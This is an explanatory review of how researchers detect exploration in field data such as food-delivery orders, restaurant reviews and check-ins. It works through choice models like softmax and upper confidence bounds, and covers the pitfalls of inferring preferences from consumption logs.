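# Exploration in field data on consumer choice and media consumption

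## Why people try new things, and why it matters for reading their choices

In research on decision-making, exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn from it, while exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the trade-off between the two mainly with artificial tasks, in which a person picks between slot machines on a screen. Other researchers look for exploration in records of ordinary consumption, including food-delivery orders, restaurant visits, supermarket purchases and music streams. Economists and recommender systems (software that selects which items to show a user) also treat these records as evidence of what people like. But if someone ordered a dish to find out whether they would like it, the order is weaker evidence of liking than it appears.

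Morishita and Suzuki (2026) describe the standard illustration, the "restaurant problem", in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*. A person moves to a new city, tries several restaurants and settles on a favourite. Each time they go out to dinner after that, they choose between going back and trying somewhere else. If they try new places too often, they miss good dinners at the favourite, but if they do so too rarely, they may never find a better restaurant.

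People can end up at a new restaurant in several ways. In directed exploration, a diner chooses the restaurants they are most uncertain about. In random exploration, a diner varies their choices without targeting any particular restaurant, as when a newcomer to a neighbourhood picks places more or less haphazardly until they know which ones are good. Decision noise is variability that serves no purpose, as when a diner taps the wrong restaurant in an app or chooses without paying attention. A diner may also go somewhere new because they expect the food to be better than at their usual place, which is exploitation even though the restaurant is new to them.

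### Rules for choosing

Each of these ideas has a mathematical form. The softmax rule turns expected values into probabilities of choice. If V(i) is the expected value of option i, the chooser picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(V(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(V(j)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available options and τ, the "temperature", sets how variable the choices are. With τ near zero the chooser takes the best option almost every time; with a large τ all options become about equally likely. Softmax sends people to inferior options now and then, but their uncertainty plays no part in it.

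The upper confidence bound rule brings uncertainty in. The chooser gives each option a score and takes the highest:

score(i) = V(i) + β × σ(i)

Here σ(i) is the standard deviation of the chooser's belief about the option's value. The term β × σ(i) is the uncertainty bonus, the extra value an option gets for being uncertain. If β is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty and the chooser avoids uncertainty. σ measures ignorance about how good a restaurant is on average, not how much its cooking varies from night to night. A regular customer can know the average quality of an erratic kitchen quite precisely. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) treat Thompson sampling as a leading account of random exploration. In Thompson sampling, the chooser instead draws one value at random from their belief about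 each option and takes the option with the highest draw, so choices vary more where beliefs are vaguer.

Suppose a diner gives a familiar restaurant, A, an expected value of 4.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and an untried one, B, an expected value of 4.0 with an uncertainty of 0.6, in arbitrary points of enjoyment. With β = 0.5, A scores 4.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.25 and B scores 4.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.30, so the diner chooses B despite expecting to enjoy it less. Any β above 0.4 produces the same choice, while at β = −0.5 the diner chooses A, which scores 4.15 to B's 3.70. Under softmax with τ = 0.2, the diner would choose B about 27% of the time, however uncertain B was, and under Thompson sampling about 37% of the time.

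Researchers can also combine the rules by putting the scores, instead of the expected values, into the softmax formula. B's share then rises to about 56%. In such a model, β measures directed exploration and τ measures everything else that makes choices vary, so τ includes both random exploration and decision noise.

### What a trial is worth

Ordering from B can be worthwhile because the diner will order again, even though A looks better for tonight's dinner alone. For simplicity, we can assume that A is worth exactly 4.2, that the diner's belief about B is normally distributed with mean 4.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and that a single order reveals B's true value.

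The trial costs 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2 in expectation, and the diner pays this once. Afterwards the diner goes to whichever restaurant is better. If B turns out worse than A, the diner returns to A and loses nothing more. If B turns out better, the diner gains the difference on every later order. The expected gain per later order is therefore the average of max(B − 4.2, 0), which for a normal distribution is

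σ × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))], with d = (4.2 − 4.0)/0.6 ≈ 0.333

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The numbers give 0.6 × (0.377 − 0.123) ≈ 0.153. Put differently, B has about a 37% chance of beating A, and when it does it wins by about 0.41 on average. One later order returns 0.153, less than the 0.2 that the trial cost. Two return about 0.305, so the trial pays if two or more orders follow, and with ten the diner comes out about 1.33 ahead.

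Most of the gain comes from B's uncertainty. If that uncertainty were halved to 0.3 with the same expected value, the gain per later order would drop to about 0.045, and the diner would need five later orders to make up for the expected loss from trying B. B's score under the upper confidence bound rule would also fall, to 4.15, so the rule would pick A. But the rule is only an approximation, so with β fixed at 0.5 it recommends B at the original uncertainty of 0.6 even on a diner's last night in town, when there are no later orders to benefit. Tomov and colleagues note that perfect exploration is computationally intractable beyond the simplest cases, which is why people and animals must rely on shortcuts.

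Exploring is more useful when more orders lie ahead, so experimenters can separate useful variability from useless variability by changing how many choices remain. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, introduced the Horizon Task for this purpose. Participants play short games with two slot machines. The experimenters dictate the first four plays to control what each participant knows, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, repeated the experiment and confirmed its two main results. On the first free choice, participants with six choices picked the lesser-known machine more often than participants with only one, which is directed exploration. They also more often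 picked the machine that had paid less so far, even when they had seen both machines equally often. Slips and inattention alone don't obviously explain why this variability increased when there was more to gain from learning.

Some of the apparent randomness has causes that the analyst missed. Wang and Wilson gave participants the same opening plays twice, several minutes apart and without telling them, and checked whether they made the same choice both times. At least 14% of the variability depended systematically on what the participants had seen. The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it may include influences unrelated to the machines. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant after seeing an ex-partner go in. The diner has a definite reason, but a researcher who doesn't know about the ex-partner would record the choice as noise.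 Purchase logs often omit such reasons.

### What exploration should look like in a purchase log

Order logs don't show what diners believe, so researchers look for exploration signatures, which are patterns in choice data that a theory of exploration predicts. The most direct signature is the uncertainty bonus. Among options with similar expected value, people who explore in a directed way should favour the more uncertain one. *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence of this in orders from the delivery company Deliveroo. Researchers need a proxy for each customer's uncertainty to run this test, and the quality of the proxy limits what the test can show.

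Exploration theories also predict switching after bad outcomes, since a poor meal at A lowers A's expected value relative to the alternatives. Such switching is weak evidence of exploration on its own, because a pure exploiter who learns from experience would also switch, as would someone who simply stays after a good result and leaves after a bad one. eLife's editors, in their assessment of *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, a laboratory study of such habits, note that these habits can confound the interpretation of behaviour that seems to follow uncertainty. Satiation, a temporary fall in an item's value after recent or frequent consumption, can also produce switching, even without a bad meal.

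People should also explore less as they gain experience. As a customer learns about the restaurants nearby, σ shrinks, the bonuses shrink with it, and the share of orders that go to untried places should fall. But habit produces the same decline. Economists use the term state dependence for any effect of past choices on present ones that remains after accounting for stable tastes. Laboratory researchers face a version of this problem. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, adding a tendency to repeat earlier choices improved the model's fit and made its measure of directed exploration easier to interpret. A customer's order count is also an imperfect measure of what they know. Morishita and Suzuki point out that people can learn from others' experience, for instance through online reviews, and so let others do the exploring.

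Finally, people explore through generalisation, using experience with one option to predict the value of similar ones. Someone who has enjoyed two noodle bars has reason to expect to like a third, so exploration should cluster near things the person already likes. Generalisation changes both parts of the score. Suppose good meals at similar places raise the expected value of B from 4.0 to 4.1 and cut its uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.4. With β = 0.5 the score is still 4.30 and the diner still orders from B, but more of the score now comes from expected value and less from uncertainty, which the order alone cannot show.

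### Novelty is not the same as uncertainty

An untried restaurant is usually both novel (the diner has not encountered it before) and uncertain (the diner does not know how good it is). But familiar things can be uncertain too. A person buying a familiar toy as a gift may have little idea whether the child will enjoy it. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain an experiment in which 122 people aged 8 to 27 searched for coins in hiding spots. Each new round included some spots from earlier rounds and one that participants had never seen, but the chances of finding a coin were reset everywhere, so familiar spots began each round as uncertain as new ones. When two spots had similar expected value, participants tended to choose the more novel one (58.7% of trials) and slightly tended to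 avoid the more uncertain one (chosen on 46.2%).

People can also keep seeking novelty after it stops being useful. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for monetary rewards explored new parts of the task even when doing so did not help them. A log of first purchases would therefore contain many choices that look like information-seeking but have a different motive.

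Later purchases may help distinguish a novelty bonus from an uncertainty bonus. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, the novelty bonus applies only to options a person has no information about, whereas an uncertainty bonus shrinks gradually as the person learns more. On that account, a diner who wants only novelty has no special reason to return to B after a middling meal, but one with a positive uncertainty bonus might return several times before concluding that B is no better than A.

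### Reading values from choices

Platforms also explore, by showing items they are uncertain about in order to learn about the items or the user. This practice is called system-side exploration. A delivery app might place a newly listed restaurant at the top of the screen to find out whether customers want it, and a streaming service might add a song the listener has never played there to a playlist to learn more about the listener. If the listener lets the song play, the log gains a discovery, meaning a person's first recorded consumption of an item, whatever the reason for it. The listener may not have wanted to explore, and the discovery may not be a first encounter, since the listener may have known the song for years before opening an account.

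Anyone who reads such a log as evidence of taste relies on revealed preference, the inference that a person values what they chose above what they could have chosen instead. Recommender systems apply it to implicit feedback, meaning the clicks, plays and orders they treat as evidence of liking. A value learner is any system that infers what a person values from what the person does, including recommender systems and statistical models of consumer demand. Revealed preference works well enough when people exploit. When they explore, their choices follow V + βσ instead of V alone, and a value learner that ignores βσ would rank B above A even though the diner expects to like A more. If β is negative, the learner would instead underestimate how much people expect to like untried items.

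Laboratory studies disagree about the sign of β. In a study by Tomov and colleagues, 31 people chose between "safe" machines, which always paid the same amount, and "risky" ones, whose payouts varied around a fixed average. Participants leaned towards the risky machine when the expected payoffs were equal, and in the fitted model the difference in uncertainty had about as much weight as the difference in expected value (0.175 against 0.166). Adults in the coin-search task of Nussenbaum and colleagues leaned the other way, choosing the more uncertain spot on 41.9% of trials with near-equal values, while children showed no reliable preference. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026) found both tendencies in one task. Its 194 participants drew cards to learn which decks held more of a given colour, and earned nothing until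 a later test. They mostly sampled where they were more uncertain, but on the roughly one-fifth of trials where they knew least about the options overall, they chose the better-known one. Abir and colleagues interpret this as a way of saving mental effort. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012) proposes that people want to learn about the unknown but also want to avoid it because it may be dangerous, and that these competing motives explain the mixed evidence. A customer choosing dinner has reasons on both sides. Many more dinners probably lie ahead, which favours trying B, but a bad meal wastes money and an evening, and in an unfamiliar city nearly every restaurant is an unknown. Only field data can settle whether β is positive for such a customer.

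## Food-delivery orders: the Deliveroo study

Schulz and colleagues looked for exploration in 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed through Deliveroo, whose app takes orders for many restaurants. Two of the six researchers worked in the company's data science team. The researchers counted an order as exploration if the customer had not tried the restaurant before, and tested whether these orders showed the patterns that laboratory theories predict.

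*Exploration in the wild*, a preprint that Schulz, Bhui and colleagues posted in December 2018, claims that uncertainty directs customers' exploration, that customers adjust how much they explore to the average quality of restaurants in their city, and that they use restaurants' features to steer their exploration towards promising places. The article published in 2019 adds that exploratory orders turned out worse on average and that customers generalised across cuisine types more strongly after bad orders. It keeps the earlier claim about uncertainty, stating that people actively try to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants.

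*Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* later reused the orders to study how people compare restaurants. It reports that they date from February and March 2018 and cover 30,552 restaurants, 180 cuisine types and 197 cities. On average, each customer placed about eight orders, or roughly one a week, and each city had about 155 restaurants. A customer who never ordered from the same place twice would still have tried only about 5% of the restaurants in an average city, so customers had many left to explore and good reason to generalise from those they had tried.

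With this many orders, even very small effects are statistically detectable. Suppose an analyst splits the orders into two equal groups and finds that 50.0% of one group and 50.2% of the other are exploratory. If the orders were independent, that difference would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Orders by the same customer are not independent, so the real margin of error is wider, but a statistically significant effect in these data could still be too small to matter for any one customer's choices.

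### Why first orders turn out worse

Customers who explore accept worse meals now, on average, in return for better ones later. Exploratory orders had worse outcomes than other orders, which fits this account, but customers with no interest in learning would produce the same difference.

A hypothetical diner expects every untried restaurant to be worth 4.0 points of enjoyment, and the true values vary around 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The diner always orders from the restaurant where they currently expect the best meal, with no uncertainty bonus, and one order reveals a restaurant's true value. They try new restaurants until one turns out better than 4.0, then keep ordering from it. Their first orders are worth 4.0 on average and their repeat orders about 4.48. This gap arises because they return only to restaurants they liked, even though they never gave up a meal they expected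 to be better.

To show that customers accept a lower expected outcome in exchange for information, researchers would need to know what each customer expected before ordering. They can't infer this from the average outcome of first orders.

### Orders from before the data begin

Deliveroo was operating before February 2018, so many customers probably already had favourites when the two months of data began. If an analyst starts counting in February, the first order from an old favourite looks like exploration.

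This mistake can make exploration appear to decline with experience, which is one of the theory's main predictions. A customer might pick at random among five old favourites and never try anywhere else. The first order in the data would always appear to be from a new restaurant. The second would appear new 80% of the time, the third 64% and the eighth only 21%. Over eight orders, about 52% would count as exploratory, and the share would fall steadily. Researchers can avoid this by checking each customer's earlier orders or by studying only people who have just joined, but they still wouldn't know whether someone had already eaten at the restaurant in person.

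Counting old favourites as exploratory orders should raise the average outcome of those orders, so the true gap between new and familiar restaurants is probably larger than the measured one. The effect on the uncertainty result is harder to predict. Old favourites probably include many popular restaurants with a lot of public ratings, so miscounting them would make customers seem more drawn to well-known places than they are when they really explore.

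### More exploration in cities with better restaurants

Schulz and colleagues found more exploration in cities where the restaurants had better ratings. A customer in such a city has reason to expect more from a restaurant they have never tried, so they expect to give up less by trying it. The diner from the previous section has a favourite, A, worth 4.2, and chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2. If they expect 4.0 from an untried restaurant, they choose it over A about 27% of the time. If better local ratings raise that expectation to 4.1 and A stays at 4.2, the figure rises to about 38%.

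Because the calculation includes no uncertainty bonus, the city result is evidence that customers have sensible expectations about untried restaurants, which is part of exploring well, but it doesn't show that they value information. The result also depends on the favourite's lead shrinking, because if the favourite were also 0.1 better in the better city, the diner would explore no more than before.

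The comparison across cities has other weaknesses. There are at most 197 cities to compare, however many orders each contains, and they differ in more than restaurant quality. A large city may have more restaurants to try and also better ones, because competition drives out the bad ones. Causation could also run the other way. Customers who try many places are more likely to find ones that suit them, and if they rate those places highly, the city's average rating rises.

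### Public ratings and private uncertainty

The claim about uncertainty is the most important of the three, and testing it requires a proxy for what each customer doesn't know. The order records contain each restaurant's star rating, its price and the number of ratings it had at the time. An analyst can use these to estimate how much the public knows about a restaurant, but an individual customer may know much more or less.

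Suppose individual ratings of a restaurant have a standard deviation of one star. The standard error of the average rating is then about 0.32 stars for a restaurant with ten ratings and 0.03 for one with a thousand. But a customer is also unsure whether they share the public's taste. If their own enjoyment typically differs from the public average by 0.5 stars, their total uncertainty is about 0.59 stars for the first restaurant and 0.50 for the second. The customer's uncertainty is therefore less than a fifth higher for the first restaurant, even though the standard error of its average rating is ten times as large.

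An analyst who used the public figures would underestimate the uncertainty bonus. In this example, the estimate of a customer's weight on uncertainty, β, would be about a third of its true value, because a large difference in public uncertainty corresponds to a small difference in private uncertainty. A customer who weakly prefers restaurants with few ratings could therefore have a fairly strong preference for uncertainty.

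The estimate can fall further if customers allow for luck in the ratings. Suppose restaurants in a city average 4.0 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in their true quality. A 4.5-star average from only ten ratings is then probably partly luck. The best estimate of that restaurant's quality is about 4.24, compared with 4.49 for a restaurant with the same average from a thousand ratings. A customer who makes this allowance and prefers the second restaurant is choosing the one with higher expected quality, but an analyst who takes both averages at face value would conclude that the customer dislikes uncertainty. For restaurants rated below the city average, the error goes the other way, since a bad average from ten ratings is probably partly bad luck.

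Both problems could hide a real uncertainty bonus, which makes a positive finding among well-rated restaurants more convincing. Novelty, however, could create a false one. A restaurant with few ratings has often only just joined the app, and some customers may order from it because it is new, not because they are uncertain about its quality. Using the number of ratings to measure uncertainty would not separate the two motives, which can have opposite effects. In the coin-search experiment by Nussenbaum and colleagues, participants favoured novel options but slightly avoided uncertain ones.

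Analysts could use the spread of the ratings instead, but ratings may be spread out either because the kitchen is erratic or because customers disagree about very spicy food. A customer who loves spicy food may be confident of enjoying a restaurant that divides everyone else.

### Learning about one restaurant from another

The models in the study differ in what a customer learns from a meal. The simplest kind tracks each restaurant separately. Before the first order, the customer expects a restaurant to be worth m, with uncertainty σ₀. After a meal with outcome r, the new expectation is

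V = m + K × (r − m), with K = σ₀² / (σ₀² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of quality from one meal to the next. Suppose m is 4.0 and both σ₀ and s are 0.6, so that K is 0.5. A disappointing meal worth 3.0 at a noodle bar lowers the customer's expectation of that noodle bar to 3.5 and reduces their uncertainty about it from 0.6 to about 0.42. Their beliefs about every other restaurant stay exactly as they were. A customer who learned this way would have no reason to avoid other noodle bars afterwards.

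Function learning removes this restriction. The customer learns how a restaurant's value depends on features such as cuisine, price and rating, and can then make predictions about places they have never tried. Gaussian process regression is a mathematical version of this idea. It assumes that similar restaurants tend to have similar values, and describes how similar two restaurants are by a correlation, ρ, which falls as their features differ more. After one meal at the noodle bar, the expectation and variance for an untried restaurant become

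V = m + ρ × K × (r − m)

σ² = σ₀² × (1 − ρ² × K)

If ρ is zero, the customer learns nothing about the untried restaurant, and the model reduces to tracking each restaurant separately. After several meals, the model combines all of them, giving more weight to meals at similar restaurants and less to meals that add little information beyond the others.

The last component is the uncertainty bonus, βσ. An analyst can model either kind of learning with or without it, which gives four combinations. Schulz and colleagues concluded that customers generalise from features and direct their exploration at uncertainty, which corresponds to function learning with the bonus.

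Suppose, for example, that the correlation between the first noodle bar and a second one is 0.8, that the correlation between the first noodle bar and a pizzeria is 0.1, and that β is 0.5. The table shows the customer's beliefs about the two untried restaurants after a bad first meal (worth 3.0) and after a good one (worth 5.0).

| First noodle meal | Untried restaurant | Expected value | Uncertainty | Score with bonus |
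|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Second noodle bar | 3.60 | 0.49 | 3.85 |
| Bad | Pizzeria | 3.95 | 0.60 | 4.25 |
| Good | Second noodle bar | 4.40 | 0.49 | 4.65 |
| Good | Pizzeria | 4.05 | 0.60 | 4.35 |

The two restaurants differ by 0.35 in expected value in both cases, with the pizzeria ahead after a bad noodle meal and the second noodle bar ahead after a good one. The customer learns something about noodle bars from any noodle meal, good or bad, which reduces the bonus for trying another one. With the bonus included, the pizzeria leads by 0.40 after a bad meal, while the second noodle bar leads by only 0.30 after a good one. A customer who seeks out uncertainty should therefore move away from a cuisine after a bad meal more strongly than they move towards it after a good one.

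That fits the finding that customers generalised more strongly after bad orders, but there is a simpler explanation. If a customer expects four stars on a five-star scale, an order can exceed that expectation by at most one star but fall short by up to three. Bad orders can therefore be bigger surprises, so they should change beliefs more even in a customer with no uncertainty bonus. An analyst would have to compare good and bad surprises of the same size to tell the two explanations apart.

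The effect of bad orders is still useful evidence for generalisation, because fixed taste doesn't explain why the clustering by cuisine should depend on how the last meal turned out. Fixed taste alone could explain the clustering itself, since someone who has always loved noodles will keep ordering from noodle bars without learning anything from earlier orders. However, the effect of bad orders could also come from a simple habit of changing cuisine after any bad meal, which wouldn't require customers to estimate how similar the restaurants are.

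### How much the models can explain

A model with more components can nearly always fit past choices better, if only by fitting accidents. Analysts therefore estimate its parameters, such as β and the temperature, from some of the choices and use the rest to test it. For each held-out choice, the model assigns a probability to the restaurant the customer actually picked. A common score compares the average logarithm of these probabilities with the result of guessing at random:

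R² = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss of random guessing)

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen restaurant. R² rescales it so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. In a city with 155 restaurants, random guessing gives each one a probability of about 0.6%. A model with an R² of 0.2 would typically give the chosen restaurant a probability of about 1.8%, nearly three times as high. Such a model could easily beat its rivals, but its predictions of individual orders would still be very uncertain.

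Held-out testing also can't rule out an explanation that applies equally to the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. A customer who loves noodles, for example, orders them in both. A function-learning model can pick up this taste from the early orders and predict the later ones well, even though the customer knew their own taste all along and learned nothing about it. A fairer test would include a rival model in which customers have stable differences in taste and tend to repeat past orders.

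The app's own ranking could have a similar effect. Deliveroo's *Other Policies* (2026) describes a homepage ranking based mainly on how likely each user is to order, judged partly from their order history. If the company ranked restaurants similarly in 2018, customers could have moved between similar restaurants because the app placed those restaurants near the top.

Laboratory researchers can check a model's account of learning more directly than order records allow. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, participants searched for rewards among options arranged either by position or by abstract features. A Gaussian process model that generalised between similar options predicted their choices best in both settings. In a final round, participants also estimated the rewards of particular options and rated their confidence, and the model predicted these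 answers too. Deliveroo's order records contain no confidence ratings. A short survey asking customers how much they expected to enjoy a restaurant, and how sure they were, would test the uncertainty claim better than more order data.

Schulz has argued that current theories of learning can describe behaviour outside the laboratory, but that researchers also need to account for motives such as fun and empowerment (roughly, a person's sense of having influence over what happens). He made this argument in the abstract of a talk, listed by the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2021), that covered the food-delivery orders and a range of online games.

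## Restaurant visits, reviews and movement in cities

Delivery data don't include meals eaten in restaurants. To study those meals, researchers use online reviews, check-ins (posts in which an app's users tell their friends where they are) and location records from mobile phones. None of these sources shows which other restaurants a diner considered.

Reviews include a star rating, so they contain some evidence of satisfaction. But people don't review every meal. Suppose a diner eats out 50 times in a year, 10 times at new restaurants and 40 at old favourites, and reviews only the new ones. In the review data, this diner would appear to explore on every visit, when the true share is 20%.

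Check-ins can capture repeat visits, but users may be more likely to check in at a fashionable new restaurant than at their usual lunch place. Phone records don't depend on anyone choosing to post, but the analyst has to infer which venue the person visited. *One rule does not fit all* (Napoli, Karsai and Moro, 2024) uses records in which a stay of between five minutes and a day counts as a visit and is linked to a venue within 200 metres. On a street full of restaurants, a wrong match could make a return visit look like a first one. Phone records also don't show whether the person enjoyed the meal.

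Economists nevertheless use visits to estimate preferences. *Estimating Heterogeneous Consumer Preferences for Restaurants and Travel Time* (Athey, Blei and colleagues, 2018) uses the movements of several thousand phone users to estimate what kinds of restaurant each person likes and how far they will travel. It also predicts where customers would go after a restaurant closed and compares the predictions with what happened. A model can do well on this test without distinguishing diners who like a restaurant from diners who are trying it out.

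### Why diners pass over the top-rated restaurant

*Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, the study that reused the Deliveroo orders, draws mainly on Yelp reviews. It covers 53,118 reviews by 4,591 users, each of whom had written at least 100, and treats every review as a choice to visit. Because Yelp doesn't record which alternatives a user considered, the researchers assumed that each user had compared all restaurants of the same category in the same neighbourhood, such as the pizza restaurants in one part of Pittsburgh. They then reconstructed the star ratings users would have seen at the time.

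Users chose the top-rated restaurant somewhat less often when the average rating in the set was higher. If the coefficient is per star, each extra star of average rating lowered the odds of choosing the top-rated restaurant by about 8%, whereas doubling the number of restaurants roughly halved those odds. The researchers found an effect in the same direction in 565,661 Yelp check-ins and in the Deliveroo orders.

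This could be exploration, since a diner gives up less by trying something else when the alternatives are good. But a softmax choice rule with no uncertainty bonus would produce the same pattern, and could also explain why Deliveroo customers explored more in cities with better-rated restaurants.

A stricter test uses only visits to the two best restaurants in each set. Under softmax, the odds of choosing the best over the second best depend only on the values of those two. A worse third restaurant can reduce visits to both, but only by the same proportion. But in the Yelp data, users favoured the best restaurant over the second best less strongly when the remaining restaurants had higher ratings. This rules out simple softmax with fixed values if the gap between the top two stays the same. The gap tends to be smaller in better sets, but the main effect remained when the researchers controlled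 for it.

They favour relative valuation, in which a diner judges each restaurant against the others. In one version, the diner divides each restaurant's value by the total for the set. Suppose the best two restaurants are worth 4.5 and 4.0, and a third improves from 2.0 to 3.5. The total rises from 10.5 to 12.0, so the scaled difference between the best two shrinks from 0.048 to 0.042, even though neither has changed. With a temperature of 0.04 on this scale, the probability that the diner chooses the best over the second best falls from about 77% to 74%.

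A laboratory follow-up supports this account over exploration. Sixty-two participants saw sets of real restaurants and either chose one or said how satisfied they would expect to be with one of them. They too chose the top-rated restaurant less often in better sets. The choices were hypothetical, so participants could not learn whether they liked a restaurant by choosing it. Their expected satisfaction also fell as the other restaurants improved, by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale for each extra star of average rating. This expected satisfaction depended more on the other restaurants among people whose choices did too.

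Another result in the Yelp data fits poorly with an uncertainty bonus. Users were more likely to choose the top-rated restaurant if it had more reviews, while someone drawn to uncertainty should, other things equal, prefer one with fewer. Popularity complicates the comparison, because a restaurant in a good location attracts both customers and reviews. Choosing a lower-rated restaurant is also not in itself exploration, since a diner who returns every week to a favourite four-star pizzeria is exploiting, even if the place next door has 4.5 stars.

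### Expectations and the rating after the meal

Yelp users also rated a restaurant further above its previous average when the other restaurants nearby had higher ratings. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* attributes this to diners expecting less of their chosen restaurant when those around it are highly rated, which makes the same meal a more pleasant surprise.

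A purely statistical explanation is also possible. Restaurants in good neighbourhoods may tend to be good themselves, and a restaurant's average rating is an imperfect measure of its quality. Highly rated neighbours would then indicate that a restaurant is somewhat better than its own average suggests, so new ratings would tend to exceed that average even if expectations didn't change. The laboratory result still favours expectations as an explanation, because participants saw only the displayed information and rated restaurants lower when they appeared alongside better ones.

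Carrera, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Sosa (2026), in *The Bright Side of Lower Quality*, separated choosing a restaurant from experiencing it. They followed reviewers in Barcelona and Paris over several years and estimated each reviewer's quality reference, the standard to which that person compares restaurants. According to IESE Insight's *Cheap and cheerful?*, a summary from the business school of one of the researchers, the platforms were TripAdvisor and The Fork, and the reference combined a person's own past ratings with other people's.

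When choosing, diners showed loss aversion: they avoided restaurants below their reference point more strongly than they sought out restaurants above it. After the meal, the pattern reversed. Going to a lower-quality restaurant reduced satisfaction much less than the researchers would have expected, which they attribute to diners lowering their expectations. The reference point that guided choices came mainly from public information, while the later adjustment depended on diners' own past experiences.

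Loss aversion can hide a wish to learn. Suppose a diner counts each point below their standard twice as heavily as a point above it, and is considering an untried restaurant whose expected quality exactly meets that standard, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The average gain and loss are both about 0.24 points, but the loss counts double, so the net value is about −0.24. This is equivalent to an uncertainty bonus with β = −0.4. If the diner also values learning at β = 0.5, an analyst who looked only at their choices would estimate β at 0.1 and conclude that the diner barely cares about information.

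The result after the meal affects estimates of how much people lose by exploring. In the earlier example, it took two later orders to make up for the expected loss from trying restaurant B. If satisfaction fell by only half as much as quality did, this loss would halve to 0.1 points and one later order would be enough.

Selection could explain part of the milder disappointment. People who go to a lower-rated restaurant often have a reason, such as a friend's recommendation or a dish they love, and they may like it more than an average customer would. Carrera and colleagues accounted for satiation and constraints on users, and they used a Heckman correction, which models who makes a choice before estimating its outcome. The correction works best with a variable that affects the choice but not satisfaction, and such variables are hard to find for restaurants. IESE Insight recommends alternating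 between higher- and lower-rated places, but an experiment that assigned people to restaurants would be a better basis for that advice.

### Ratings of a change from local food

Like expectations, the pleasure of a change might affect ratings. *Unveiling a Hidden Driver of Online Rating Bias* (2025) examines this with 651,665 reviews of 773 restaurants in Guangzhou, posted on the Chinese review site Dianping between 2009 and 2019. The researchers classed Cantonese restaurants, which serve the local cuisine, as ordinary choices, and restaurants serving one of seven other Chinese cuisines, such as Sichuan or Hunan, as variety-seeking choices.

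Diners gave the non-local restaurants about 0.065 stars more, after adjustment for factors including a restaurant's average rating and prices. This is roughly equivalent to one diner in fifteen adding a star. The gap was larger for cuisines from farther away. It narrowed by about 0.04 stars each time the number of non-local restaurants a diner had reviewed doubled, and it also narrowed as restaurants aged.

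These diners were not necessarily exploring, because the researchers define variety-seeking as switching among familiar options to avoid boredom and distinguish it from seeking unfamiliar experiences. Someone could eat at the same Sichuan restaurant every month and count as variety-seeking each time. For a resident who grew up in Sichuan, the food might be a reminder of home. A fixed liking for Sichuan food could explain the higher ratings, but a loss of novelty more readily explains why they fade with experience.

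The fading suggests caution about ratings given after a first visit. If part of a five-star rating comes from the pleasure of a change, the diner may enjoy the second and third visits less, and a system that treats the first rating as a lasting preference would overestimate that enjoyment. However, the average premium in Guangzhou is small, and it was measured between cuisines, not individual restaurants. To measure a first-visit premium, researchers would need repeated ratings of the same restaurant by the same person, including people who went back after a mediocre meal. Otherwise they would compare first visits of every quality with return visits to places that diners already liked. The same problem explains the low average outcome of first orders on Deliveroo.

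### Learning from friends' check-ins

Check-ins that identify the user let researchers compare first visits with later ones. Qiu, Shi and Whinston used such data in *Learning from Your Friends’ Check-Ins* to study how people discover restaurants and learn about them from friends. The sample covered 34,207 diners and 50 restaurants in Shanghai over 31 months, according to *In Social Media Age, New Products Need New Marketing Ideas* (McCombs School of Business). The average user checked in 36 times at 3.2 of the restaurants, so most check-ins were repeat visits. Each check-in by a friend raised a user's probability of checking in later by 4.3 percent.

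Friends often have similar tastes, so they might go to the same restaurants without learning anything from each other. Qiu and colleagues separated similar tastes from learning by looking at what happened after a user's first visit to a restaurant. Similar tastes should matter just as much after that visit, but information from friends should matter less because the user now knows the restaurant.

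Their model makes this precise. Let p be the precision of a user's belief about a restaurant's quality, which is one divided by its variance, and let q be the precision of the information in one friend's check-in. After n friends' check-ins, the variance of the belief is

1 / (p + n × q)

Suppose the user's belief about a restaurant has a standard deviation of 0.6, and a friend's check-in is a signal with a standard deviation of 1.2. The check-in lowers the variance from 0.36 to about 0.29. If the user has already eaten there once, and meals vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, the variance is 0.18 before the check-in and 0.16 after it. That drop is less than a third of the drop without the earlier visit.

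A friend's check-in had a weight of 0.83 in the user's decision before any visit, 0.41 after one visit, 0.27 after two and 0.24 after three. Qiu and colleagues conclude that learning from friends becomes statistically insignificant after two visits. Strangers' check-ins had no detectable effect at any stage. The McCombs School of Business reports that friends' check-ins also mattered more for independent restaurants than for chains. This makes sense if diners know less about independents.

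A user and their friends might also respond to the same events, such as a restaurant's advertising campaign. To deal with this, the researchers used friends' birthdays. People tend to eat out around their birthdays, so birthdays raise friends' check-ins for reasons unrelated to the restaurant's appeal to the user. With this method, the effect remained in the user's visits the following month, a period that excludes most birthday dinners the user attended.

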